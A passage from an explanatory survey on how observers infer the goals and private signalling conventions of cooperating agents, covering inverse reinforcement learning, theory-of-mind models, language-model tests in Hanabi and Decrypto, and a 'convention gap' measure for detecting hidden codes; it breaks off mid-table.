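In the first alternative, Stag is better whatever the other hunter does, so the hunters don't need to coordinate. In the second, "Stag, Hare" and "Hare, Stag" become equilibria, and the hunters mainly need to avoid both choosing Hare. New agents trained on either reward could play in ways that make no sense in the actual game.

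The problem grows quickly with team size. If five agents have ten actions each, there are 100,000 joint actions in every situation. The observed equilibrium constrains each agent's reward for only ten of them, the ones it can reach by choosing its own action while the others keep theirs. A convention makes this worse because it works by keeping the partners away from all the other outcomes.

Freihaut and Ramponi consider a stricter definition, under which a reward is feasible only if it supports every equilibrium of the original game. For the hunters, adding "Hare, Hare" would eliminate both alternatives, because under either one each hunter would gain by switching from Hare to Stag. To apply the definition to a team with a code, an observer would need to know the other codes the team might have learned. As Freihaut and Ramponi point out, computing even one equilibrium of a general game is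 intractable, so few observers could apply this definition directly.

### Does added randomness leave only one equilibrium?

They turn instead to entropy regularisation, which rewards each agent for keeping its choices somewhat random. In the resulting *quantal response equilibrium*, every agent follows the noisily rational choice model with some temperature λ, given how its partners actually behave. Freihaut and Ramponi say that the regularisation makes the equilibrium unique. If so, an observer would no longer need to work out which of several equilibria the agents had settled on.

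For uniqueness they cite a 2021 paper, apparently *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, by Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021). Its theorem covers networks of two-player contests in which suitably weighted payoffs always sum to zero. A short proof in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) shows why that condition matters. Let p and q be two quantal response equilibria with the same temperature, and let uᵢ be agent i's payoff. Then

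λ × (distance between p and q) = Σ [uᵢ(p) + uᵢ(q) − uᵢ(pᵢ, q₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(qᵢ, p₋ᵢ)]

The last two terms are agent i's payoffs when it plays its part of one equilibrium and the other agents play their parts of the second. The distance is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which is zero only if p and q are the same. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs on the right cancel, so there can be only one equilibrium. In a coordination game they may not cancel, because agents do badly when they play parts of different equilibria. The right-hand side is then positive, so p and q can differ.

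The scout game shows that they do differ. Suppose that the treasure is equally likely to be at either site. Let s be the chance that the scout follows the code "red for site 1, blue for site 2", and d the chance that the digger does. When the treasure is at site 1, stepping on red succeeds with probability d and stepping on blue with probability 1 − d, so the scout's advantage from following the code is 2d − 1. The digger's advantage is 2s − 1 for the same reason. An equilibrium must satisfy

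s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2d − 1)/λ)) and d = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2s − 1)/λ))

Babbling, with s = d = 1/2, is always a solution, and it is the only one at temperatures of 0.5 and above. Below 0.5, there are two more solutions, one for each code. At a temperature of 0.25, both players follow "red for site 1" 97.9% of the time in one and 2.1% of the time in the other. The same equations describe two people who score by choosing the same restaurant, so the result doesn't depend on the scout's private information.

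The hunters' game is similar. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, the first hunter chooses Stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. Those figures fit temperatures of 2 and 1, at which the equilibrium is indeed unique. (The paper lists 0.5 and 1, which work only as inverse temperatures.) But if both temperatures are 0.25, there is an equilibrium in which the hunters almost always choose Stag and another in which they choose it less than 3% of the time.

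*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2017) had already shown this pattern in coordination games with two players and two actions. In these games, several quantal response equilibria can exist at low temperatures, but only one exists above a critical temperature. In one example, the first player initially chooses the first action about 5% of the time. Raising that player's temperature past the critical point and then lowering it to its old value leaves the player choosing the first action 99.7% of the time, even though the payoffs and temperatures are the same as before.

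Strong regularisation guarantees a unique equilibrium, but it does so by removing the code. Swapping red and blue in any equilibrium of the scout game also gives an equilibrium. If there is only one, the swap must leave it unchanged, so the tile gives the digger no information. The remedy therefore fails for the signals an outsider finds hardest to read, those that would work equally well with their labels exchanged. Conventions that use moves of different kinds, such as rank hints and colour hints in Hanabi, could remain, because the two kinds are not interchangeable.

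### What the noise does reveal

Randomness still helps the observer, even without uniqueness. In *any* quantal response equilibrium, the first of two agents plays action a with a probability μ(a | s) that satisfies

Σ ν(b | s) R(s, a, b) = λ ln μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ ΣΣ ν(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′)

where ν(b | s) is the chance that the partner plays b. The left side is the reward for action a averaged over the partner's habits. An observer who knows the temperature and the dynamics can recover that average, up to potential shaping, but behaviour doesn't reveal the individual rewards that make it up.

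The first hunter's partner chooses Stag 89% of the time, so raising the hunter's reward for "Stag, Stag" by 1 and lowering the reward for "Stag, Hare" by about 8 would leave the hunter's average reward for choosing Stag unchanged. The hunter would behave exactly as before with this partner, but quite differently with one who preferred Hare.

Freihaut and Ramponi infer more about the payoffs in this example by assuming that the hunters share one symmetric payoff table. Each hunter faces a partner with different habits, so there are two equations. Together they show that Stag is worth 3 more than Hare if the partner chooses Stag, and Hare is worth about 1 more than Stag if the partner chooses Hare. This rules out both misleading games in the table above, but it doesn't distinguish between payoff tables that have these same differences.

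They also prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant in zero-sum games where it splits into one term for each player's action. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) also gives identifiability results for zero-sum games with entropy regularisation. Neither result helps much with conventions, because players in a two-player zero-sum game have no common interest to coordinate on. Also, if the hunters' rewards split this way, each hunter's best choice would not depend on the other's.

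Conventions that agents follow more consistently also take more data to decode, because an observer learns little about actions the agents rarely try. With entropy regularisation, Freihaut and Ramponi's upper bound on the number of samples needed grows with the inverse fourth power of the probability of the rarest action. If that probability falls from 10% to 1%, the bound rises 10,000-fold, though real cases may need far fewer samples.

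Economists have worked out how much variation in the other players' behaviour would be enough. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, studied firms whose profits depend on their rivals' actions. Suppose that there are M possible situations and that a firm's profit depends on its rivals through K independent features of their actions. The number of different rival strategies the observer must see is at least

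(MK − 1) / (M − 1), rounded up

With two situations and one rival who has two actions, the observer needs three strategies. If nothing restricts how profit depends on the rival, the observer must also see the game under two different sets of dynamics. With four such rivals and at least 16 situations, the observer needs 17 strategies, or six if each rival's effect on profit adds to the others'.

Liu and Lin point out that an effect can be identified and still be poorly measured. Three rival strategies that choose an action 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time satisfy the count requirement but reveal very little. If the differences between strategies shrink tenfold, the observer needs roughly 100 times as much data to measure the effect of one rival, and 10,000 times as much to measure an effect that depends on two rivals jointly. In data on US airlines, even the best-measured effect that depended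 on a rival had an interval 52.7 units wide on a log-odds scale, while the firms' observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units.

Liu and Lin assume that payoffs stay the same across all the data, and they warn against pooling markets of different, unknown types. Hidden conventions create the same problem. If an observer pools equal numbers of scout teams with opposite codes, the tiles will look unrelated to where the treasure is, as though every scout were babbling, even though the diggers find it every time.

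An observer must also know what kind of equilibrium the agents are playing. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, developed separate methods for five kinds, including full cooperation and several forms of self-interested play. They note that an observer can't tell the kind from actions alone. They also explain why multiple equilibria are a particular problem for Bayesian methods. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the record under each candidate reward. If a reward supports two codes, that probability is undetermined until someone specifies how likely each code is.

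### Separating a goal from the way an agent pursues it

All of these results assume that the agents are at least roughly good at pursuing their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. The observer knows the agent's behaviour π in every situation and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

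Any reward at all belongs to some such pair, since a planner could ignore the reward and produce π regardless. One might hope to exclude such contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and showed that these three explanations are about as simple as any:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner just produces π.
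- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does, and its planner takes the largest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever π does, and its planner takes the smallest immediate reward.

The fitted reward in the previous section is an explanation of the second sort, because it rewarded the scout for stepping on the tile that matched the treasure, which the scout did anyway.

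Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives a pair that fits equally well. An agent that pursues R well behaves exactly like one that has −R as its goal and always chooses the worst action for it. Describing the reversal takes only a few extra symbols, so a preference for simplicity can't separate a goal from its opposite.

In the scout game, cross-play produces some pairs whose codes clash. An observer who can see the treasure will find their record identical to that of a team that wants to avoid it. Behaviour that points to the opposite goal can therefore arise without a perverse agent.

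Unlike the ambiguity between seeking and avoiding, this one doesn't go away when the observer sees more. It remains even in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, where the observer knows from the start how the agent behaves in every situation. It can also lead to high regret, which is how much better the observer could have scored against the true reward by acting otherwise. If any reward is possible, then whatever the observer does on the agent's behalf, there is some reward under which the regret is at least half the largest possible.

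A poker hand illustrates the problem. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he does. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

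Alice's behaviour when she already knew Bob's cards could settle the question in practice, just as seeing the treasure distinguishes the two digging teams. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this conclusion relies on assumptions about how people pursue their goals. They suggest that looking inside Alice's algorithm could also help, since one version of her would compute card probabilities and the other would assess Bob's manner. That requires knowing what the algorithm's internal variables stand for.

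The simplicity result is limited because it depends on the programming language, and one could contrive a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. The further claim that sensible explanations of human behaviour are more complex than the silly ones rests on qualitative arguments about how intricate human biases are. For trained agents, it may also be fairly safe to assume competence, because training favours behaviour that earns reward. But that assumption relies on knowledge of how the agents were made rather than on the record of their play, and it is less secure when an agent has a partner it never trained with.

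### Kindness or self-interest?

With enough assumptions about how agents choose, observers can separate some motives that look alike. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied agents that care about one another. In a group of n agents, agent i pursues

Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + αᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ rₖ(s, aₖ)

where rᵢ is its own reward, the sum covers the other members' own rewards, and αᵢ is its altruism. An agent with αᵢ = 0 is selfish, one with αᵢ = 1 weighs the others' average reward as heavily as its own, and one with a negative αᵢ wants the others to do badly.

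A cook who keeps passing onions to a colleague who likes making soup may care about the colleague or may just enjoy passing onions. If the next colleague has no interest in soup, a cook who enjoys passing onions will keep passing them, and one who was being kind will stop.

Villin and Dimitrakakis proved a general version of this. If n + 1 agents are available for an n-player game, observing each agent in two sufficiently different groups identifies its altruism exactly and its own reward up to a constant. "Sufficiently different" means that the partners' behaviour must change what happens after the agent's actions in enough independent ways. Observing a single group isn't enough to determine the agents' own rewards, even if the observer knows each agent's altruism.

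The experiments used randomly generated three-player games with 512 situations, and measured error on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing. The best method had an altruism error of 0.024 with data from several groups, and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. A second method, which assumed that agents play a quantal response equilibrium, had an error of 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with several. That assumption was correct here because the demonstrations came from such equilibria, but the method did much worse in four-player games.

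Three slightly hostile cooks worked in pairs in a kitchen based on Overcooked. The best method's altruism error was 0.076 with data from one pair and 0.008 with data from all three. The method of Haynam and colleagues, which averages over what the partner is likely to do, had an error of 0.080 with one pair. Because the two methods nearly tied on one pair, the improvement seems to have come more from the extra pairs than from the choice of algorithm. Villin and Dimitrakakis also used the rewards inferred by the averaging method to build an AI cook. When they raised its intended altruism, its human-like partner did no better and sometimes did worse.

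The theorem assumes that the agents know one another's rewards, that they are equally altruistic towards everyone, and that each agent's own reward depends only on the situation and its own actions. It also assumes that each group plays a quantal response equilibrium. Villin and Dimitrakakis state that this equilibrium is unique for any given reward, which is false for coordination games at low temperatures. Their best method doesn't rely on uniqueness, because it checks only how closely each agent's behaviour matches a good response to its current partners.

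Private conventions can make the equilibrium assumption false. A scout that wants only to help its partner will mislead a new digger that uses the opposite code until one of them adapts. An observer who assumed that the new pair was in equilibrium would conclude that the scout was hostile.

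## Do theory-of-mind models read conventional play any better?

Unlike basic IRL, a theory-of-mind model represents what each agent believes and what it expects the others to do. That ought to help with the scout, whose steps make sense only as messages to the digger.

Researchers build theory-of-mind models in several ways. In Bayesian inverse planning, the observer specifies how agents with certain goals and beliefs would plan, then uses Bayes' rule to infer their goals and beliefs from their actions. The beliefs can be nested, so that one agent's plan depends on what it expects another to infer. A learned observer is a neural network trained on records of many agents, without a hand-written planning model. Researchers have also begun asking language models what a player meant or will do next.

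### Treating a team as one mind

Inverse planning works well in an experiment from *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023). A human and a robot move around a maze with locked doors, coloured keys and four coloured gems, one of which the human wants. The robot can fetch keys and open doors, and the human may give it an instruction in English at the start. An observer has to work out which gem the team is trying to reach.

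A complete model would represent what the robot believes about the goal, what the human expects the robot to infer, and so on. Ying and colleagues avoid this by treating the team as a single agent with one goal g and one joint plan π_g. The human's instruction u describes part of the plan, and both players act on it. The observer then computes

P(g | u, actions) ∝ P(g) · P(u | π_g) · Π P(a₁ | π_g) P(a₂ | π_g)

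where a₁ and a₂ are the two players' actions at each step and the product runs over all the steps so far. The action probabilities come from the noisily rational choice model. For the instruction, the program picks out the important things the plan requires of the robot, such as opening a door, and GPT-3 estimates how likely a person would be to request them in those words.

Suppose the human asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The human can reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is closer to a red door. So before anyone has moved, the request suggests that the human wants the yellow or blue gem.

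Ying and colleagues compared the program with 120 people on 20 scenarios. Half of the people saw the instructions and half did not. The program's judgments had a correlation of 0.965 with people's when both had the instructions and 0.925 when neither did. Both were also good at finding the right gem:

| Average probability given to the true goal | At the start | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
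| **People, with instructions** | 51% | 56% | 94% |
| **Program, with instructions** | 64% | 65% | 99% |
| **People, without instructions** | 23% | 44% | 92% |
| **Program, without instructions** | 25% | 55% | 98% |

The researchers tuned only the temperature to match people's answers, and the match stayed close over a wide range of temperatures. But they report that small departures from good play, such as the human standing idle for a few steps, could throw the program off.

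But the observer in this experiment already shares the team's language. GPT-3 can supply P(u | π_g) because it learned English, as had all 120 participants. If the team had privately swapped the words "red" and "blue", the same calculation would at first favour the wrong gem, and the observer would do better without the instruction. The players' movements would eventually correct the mistake, because a blue key opens a blue door whatever anyone calls it. Tiles in the scout game have no such effect that could correct an observer's mistake.

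Treating the team as one mind partly corrects the scout calculation. If the observer sees the treasure and the digs as well as the steps, and the temperature stays at 1, each successful dig has a probability of 73% under "wants the treasure found" and 50% under "likes red". After ten successful rounds with seven red steps, the true goal is e³, or about 20, times as probable as "likes red".

A third hypothesis is that the team wants the treasure found and also likes red. It predicts the digs as well as the true goal does and predicts the steps better, so every ten such rounds multiply its odds against the true goal by about 2.2, as in the original calculation. The observer has found the real goal but still infers that the team likes red, because the model has no other explanation for the more frequent red steps.

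### What the observer knows in advance

Other inverse-planning models succeed because the observer is told different parts of the answer at the start. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) gave the observer the agents' rewards and had it infer who was on whose team. Three hunters moved around a grid containing two stags and two hares. A hare was worth 1 point to whoever caught it. A stag was worth 20, but at least two hunters had to corner it together and split the points.

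The program works out how the hunters would move under each possible set of alliances. It assumes that allies plan as if one mind controlled them, and that a hunter outside the alliance chooses the best response to what it expects the others to do. It then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the alliances that better predict the observed moves. The program's judgments closely matched those of 37 people who watched nine scenes, and a single move was often enough to reveal a team. In one scene, a hunter seemed to be following another towards a stag but then turned back for a hare, and both the people's and the program's judgments changed.

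This observer knows the map, what each animal is worth and how hunters plan. The hunters reveal their alliances by converging on the same stag. Shum and colleagues proposed tests in environments where convergence is not a reliable clue, which would be closer to the problem of private signals. The observer would probably mistake two allies whose agreed signal was to walk apart for hunters working alone.

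Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, built theory of mind into IRL to study teams whose members have to infer one another's goals during the task. Their program starts with a list of profiles, which are possible rewards for each partner. It estimates how an agent's beliefs about its partner would have changed as the partner acted, then looks for the reward that would make the agent's own behaviour a good response to the partner it believed it had.

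The method was tested on a simulated rescue in which a Medic and an Explorer had to evacuate each victim together. It assumes that teammates coordinate without explicit communication. The Medic could call for help, but the observer didn't have to decode the call, because one of the features supplied for the Explorer's reward was its distance from a teammate who had called.

When the profiles included the partner's true reward, or only rough approximations of it, the inferred rewards produced behaviour similar to the original. The program's estimates never settled when it assumed that the partner had exactly the opposite goals. This failure is more useful than the one in the scout calculation, where the observer became steadily more certain of the wrong answer.

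Even the successful runs got some of the goals wrong. The Medic's true reward put 63% of its weight on evacuating victims and 3% on waiting. The program was given the Explorer's true reward, but its estimate of the Medic's put 25% on evacuating and 27% on waiting. A Medic often has to wait for the Explorer before it can evacuate anyone, and the program seems to have mistaken some of that waiting for a preference. The observer who decided the scout liked matching tiles to treasure made the same kind of mistake.

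### Why deeper reasoning can't supply the code

One might hope that an observer could work out a private code by thinking harder about what the scout expects the digger to think. The rational speech act model is a standard way to formalise such reasoning. It starts with a literal listener, who takes a message a at face value and updates a belief about the state x. A speaker then chooses messages with that listener in mind, and a more sophisticated listener interprets them by reasoning about the speaker:

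L₀(x | a) ∝ T(a, x) · P(x)

S₁(a | x) ∝ L₀(x | a)^α

L₁(x | a) ∝ S₁(a | x) · P(x)

T(a, x) is 1 if message a is literally true in state x and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the prior, and α controls how strongly the speaker prefers messages that lead the listener to the truth. The next speaker, S₂, chooses a message based on how L₁ would interpret it, and the recursion can continue for any number of levels.

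In the scout game, a tile has no literal meaning, so T is 1 for both colours at both sites. Whether the literal listener sees red or blue, it still believes the treasure is at site 1 with probability 70%. Since both tiles leave the listener with the same belief, the speaker has no reason to prefer one and steps on each half the time. The next listener knows this, so it learns nothing from the tile and keeps the 70% belief. The same holds at every later level, whatever the value of α.

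A small change to the rules makes the recursion work. Suppose the scout may step on red only if the treasure is at site 1, but may always step on blue. Red now has a literal meaning, while blue is still compatible with both sites. A listener who reasons about the scout will realise that a scout with treasure at site 1 would probably have chosen red. With α = 2, the listener's belief in site 1 after seeing *blue* changes as follows:

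| Listener | Tiles have no literal meaning | Red allowed only for site 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal (L₀)** | 70% | 70% |
| **One level up (L₁)** | 70% | 43% |
| **Two levels up (L₂)** | 70% | 27% |
| **Three levels up (L₃)** | 70% | 14% |

After one level, the digger should respond to blue by digging at site 2. With more levels, the scout almost always uses red for site 1, and the pair approaches a perfect code. The rules created a difference between the tiles, and the reasoning strengthened it. In the original game, red and blue have identical roles at the start, so any procedure that treats identical things identically will not produce a code.

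Nested planning runs into the same problem. If the simplest scout steps on tiles at random, the higher levels only reproduce the babbling equilibrium. If the modeller instead gives the simplest scout the habit of stepping on red for site 1, every higher level adopts that code, but only because the modeller supplied it. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot also depended on a literal robot at the lowest level of its reasoning.

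Everyday requests are more like the modified game. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who asks a robot for "the red key" when there are several. The words rule out keys of other colours, and the person's movements suggest which door they want to open, so the robot can work out which red key they mean. A robot that followed only the words might bring the wrong one.

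Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also found that an outside observer should learn from both agents' actions, but a robot on the team shouldn't treat its own actions as evidence of the person's goal. Otherwise, it might conclude from its own inaction that the person didn't need help.

Hanabi falls between these cases. A hint has literal content, so a player can reason from "this card is red" to "my teammate wants me to play it". But a player can't work out from the rules alone that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", as it did for one of the Other-Play agents. *The Convention Gap* (2026) found that human players, too, sometimes respond to hints by playing a different card from the one that would be safest on a literal reading.

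### Observers that learn from many agents

An observer that can't work out the code by reasoning has to learn it from data. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, trace the use of theory of mind in AI back to ToMnet, which Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in 2018. ToMnet is a fairly simple network that trains on many different artificial agents so that it can watch a new one briefly, summarize how it tends to behave, and predict its next actions.

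Such a network could handle the scout's code easily if it trained on thousands of scouts, half with each code, and could see where the treasure was. One round with a new scout would show which code that scout used, and the network could then predict every later step.

Predicting the steps would still not reveal the scout's goal, because a team that seeks the treasure and one that avoids it can use the same code. To tell them apart, the network would need data on what the diggers did and enough training examples labeled with the teams' real goals. Schwarzer and colleagues' network learned to interpret robot gestures because it was trained on labels of that kind.

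### Can language models read Hanabi?

A language model may have learned some of the conventions people use from their writing. Playing Hanabi well requires both knowing the conventions and keeping track of what each player knows, so a low score could reflect a failure at either. Several recent tests try to separate the two.

The largest is by Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, who tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies. Each model played 10 games at every team size, in up to three settings:

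- In *Watson*, the model sees the current state of the game and what the hints have directly told each player.
- In *Sherlock*, the game software also lists what each card could still be. The prompt adds strategy advice and asks the model to calculate probabilities.
- In *Mycroft*, the model has to work out what everyone knows and keep its own notes from turn to turn.

Only four of the stronger models played in all three settings. From Sherlock to Mycroft, scores fell by about 1.2 points out of 25 for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini, and about 3.7 each for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also had o4-mini compare some of its own notes and some of Grok-3-mini's with the truth. It gave itself an overall rating of 0.25 and Grok-3-mini 0.46, so tracking is a weakness.

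Yet doing the tracking for the models didn't make them strong players. In Sherlock, the best averaged about 15 to 18 points, around the lower quartile of 80,699 human games. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the models have limited ability to infer their teammates' intentions. That probably explains part of the low scores, but plain errors also contributed. Some models, for example, tried to play a green 5 on a stack that had only reached 2.

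In an experiment that bears more directly on intentions, they split each player's reasoning among several copies of a model and assigned one copy to infer what teammates had meant by their past moves. Without examples, its comments were too generic to be useful. When it was given examples, it speculated more freely, and scores in two-player games became so erratic, with one of 23 and a few below 10, that the researchers removed it from those games.

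When Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini in a team of o4-minis, the team's score fell between those of an all-Grok-3-mini team and an all-o4-mini team. Self-play agents with private codes usually score much lower than that with unfamiliar partners. The result covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that neither relied heavily on signals the other couldn't interpret.

In *LLM-Hanabi*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had each player who gave a hint write down its reason and predict how the recipient would interpret it. The recipient wrote down what it took the hint to mean, and a separate model scored how well these statements agreed. Across 14 models in five-player games, recipients averaged 79 out of 100 for inferring the hinter's reason, while hinters averaged 58 for predicting the recipient's interpretation.

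The models played poorly despite their high reading scores. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest reading score, 87, and also the highest game score, equivalent to only 7.5 points out of 25. A recipient can get credit for agreeing with a simple reason, such as "to tell you that this card is red", without recognising any convention. *Position* (2024) points out that even an agent with accurate beliefs about its own cards may still play badly. Still, models with higher reading scores tended to score higher in the game. The correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.58 between game scores and scores for predicting interpretations.

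*Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (Sun, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most specific test of conventions, using six situations that each require a single kind of inference. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right every time in five of them, including one where it had to trust a hint and play the card. It succeeded only about 20% of the time in the sixth, a finesse in which the right response was to hold on to a card that a teammate had just hinted. Adding a written account of who knew what didn't help.

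The model got the finesse right every time when a planning program limited its choice to three ranked actions. But the planner had already ranked the correct action first, so the model could have succeeded by following the ranking without understanding the signal. The 20% figure may not apply to other models. Llama 3.1 70B handled the same situation correctly in all 20 trials of one experiment and in 6 of 10 trials of another.

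Sun and colleagues also had models play full games. The baseline averaged 2.8 points out of 25, and removing the transcript of earlier turns from the prompt raised the average to 4.2. Adding a description of Hanabi conventions raised it to 6.4. A version that also tracked the partner's knowledge averaged only 3.9. These averages come from between 5 and 18 games each, and the last version used somewhat different conventions and models, so the comparison is weak. Still, it fits the other evidence that telling a model what the signals mean can help more than giving it a better record of what each player knows.

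### Would a stronger model guess the code?

The models in those Hanabi tests are no longer among the best, and current ones may well play better. Hayler and colleagues tested newer models on the cat-and-dog game, where the only difficulty is that the players have no agreed code. Instead of signaling with the light, the player who sees the animal can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the partner sees the animal too. This guarantees a score of 5, whereas an unfamiliar signal is as likely to lose 10 points as to win 10.

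The researchers gave each model the same decision 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so their signal carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall. GPT-5.2 removed it about 75% of the time. When the prompt said that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time and instead turned on the light for both animals.

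More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but it made some smaller models more likely to infer a shared convention that didn't exist. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Good reasoning helps in this game by leading a model to recognise that the code is unknown. An observer that used one of the more confident models to interpret someone else's light would risk getting a fluent explanation based on whichever meaning the model defaulted to.

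### Reading messages meant for someone else

In all of these tests, the model is a player. Lupu and colleagues put models closer to the observer's position with a word game called Decrypto. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4. Each round, Alice receives a code of three different digits and gives a public hint for each digit's keyword. Bob tries to recover the code from the hints, and so does Eve, who doesn't know the keywords. Everyone then learns the true code, so Eve builds up a list of hints for each number.

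The researchers recorded ten games by human teams and had different models take Eve's place. DeepSeek-R1 intercepted 15 codes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 14, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B about 6. So language models can sometimes read messages meant for somebody else. But Eve speaks the players' language and learns after every round what the hints referred to, and an observer of private conventions usually has neither advantage.

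The models were much worse at judging what Eve could know. When they played Alice and had to predict Eve's guess, all but one of those tested expected her to get the code right on nearly every turn, even in the first round, when she could only guess at random. Her actual success rate was about 52%. A model with access to a team's private information may therefore greatly overestimate how clear the team's signals are to outsiders.

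Sharing a language doesn't always make the hints clear, either. Lupu and colleagues built two simple programs that choose and interpret hints by word similarity, one using a set of word associations called GloVe and the other using Word2Vec. When Alice and Bob used the same set, they could choose from a large pool of loosely related words and still understand each other, while Eve found the hints harder to intercept. When partners used different sets, most games with more than 128 possible hints per keyword ended in misunderstanding. Although both programs learned their associations from ordinary text, "oil" is the 50th closest hint to "fire" in GloVe but isn't among the closest thousand in Word2Vec.

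## How can an observer tell that a move carries more than its literal meaning?

An observer who can't read a team's code may still be able to tell that the team has one, because the team will succeed more often than a literal reading of its moves can explain. On a literal reading, the tiles in the scout game carry no information about the treasure, so a dig has a 30% chance of failing at site 1 and a 70% chance at site 2. A digger who shares a code with the scout digs at site 1 in 70% of rounds and at site 2 in the rest. If the literal reading were right, 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 70%, or 42%, of these digs would fail, but none do. The observer can see this without knowing which colour means which site.

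*The Convention Gap* makes the same comparison in Hanabi. For N plays, the gap is

Convention gap = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

where p̂ᵢ is the probability of failure that a literal reading gives for play i, and yᵢ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. The scout and digger have a gap of +42 percentage points.

### An observer that takes every hint literally

In Hanabi, a program calculates p̂ exactly from what the player about to act can see: the partner's cards, the discard pile, the stacks on the table and every hint so far. It finds the hands consistent with this information, counts the ways the deck could have produced each one, and computes the share of those ways in which the chosen card would fail. The calculation uses everything a hint guarantees, including that the cards a "red" hint leaves out are not red, but makes no inference about why the partner chose that hint.

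Suppose hints have established that a card is red or blue and that it isn't a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card will succeed only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. The partner's hand and the discard pile show one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3, and the blue stack contains another copy of the blue 3 and one of the blue 2. These copies remain unseen:

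| | Red 2 | Red 3 | Red 4 | Red 5 | Blue 2 | Blue 3 | Blue 4 | Blue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unseen copies** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Playable?** | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Three of the eight unseen copies are playable, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If only 10% of such plays failed, the gap would be +52.5 percentage points.

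Simple counting works here because the player has no information about the other cards in their hand. If hints had shown that one of those cards was the last unseen red 2, the chosen card could not be it, and its failure probability would rise to 5/7. The program allows for this by considering the whole hand at once. Treating each card separately would have overstated the gap for pairs of human players by two points.

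### When should the gap be zero?

*The Convention Gap* proves that the expected gap is zero under three conditions:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal results, such as which cards a hint points out.
- The player acts only on what they have seen in the game, with no outside information.

To see why, we can list every deck order consistent with everything the player has seen before a certain play. A fair shuffle makes these orders equally likely at the start. The partner's recorded choices have the same literal results under every order listed, so by the condition on the partner, those choices have the same probability under each. The player's own choices do too, because the player can't tell the orders apart. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the probability of every order by the same factor, so the orders remain equally likely.

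If moves carry only their literal meaning, the literal observer's failure probabilities are correct, because its calculation assumes this. Individual plays will still turn out better or worse than predicted, but the differences average out over many games. This holds however cautious or reckless the player is, because a risky choice raises the predicted and actual failure rates equally.

The condition on the partner is strict. A partner can satisfy it by picking one of the player's cards at random and naming its colour or rank. Picking at random from the legal hints does not satisfy it, because the probability of a hint then depends on the rest of the hand. If the player holds one red card and four blue ones, only two colour hints are legal, so "red" is more likely than it would be if the other four cards were all different colours, even though it points out the same card. In simulations,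 partners that picked from the legal hints produced gaps of 0.10 to 0.53 points.

The researchers also simulated 12 combinations of partner and player that met all three conditions. The gap was −0.01 points over 2,059,997 plays, and none of the 12 results differed significantly from zero. The players ranged from very cautious to very reckless, with predicted failure rates between 11% and 71%. One small subset of plays showed an unexplained positive gap in several runs, but it did not reappear in 200,000 further games with a design fixed in advance.

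If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, an expected gap above or below zero therefore means that the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content. An observer can't always confirm those conditions from records of real games. In the public logs of human games, for example, players may have chatted or seen the same shuffle before.

### Gaps for people and rule-based agents

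The researchers compared three kinds of two-player Hanabi team. The human pairs played on a public website. The games that paired people with AI came from an earlier study, and the researchers simulated games among seven agents that follow fixed lists of rules.

| | Plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap |
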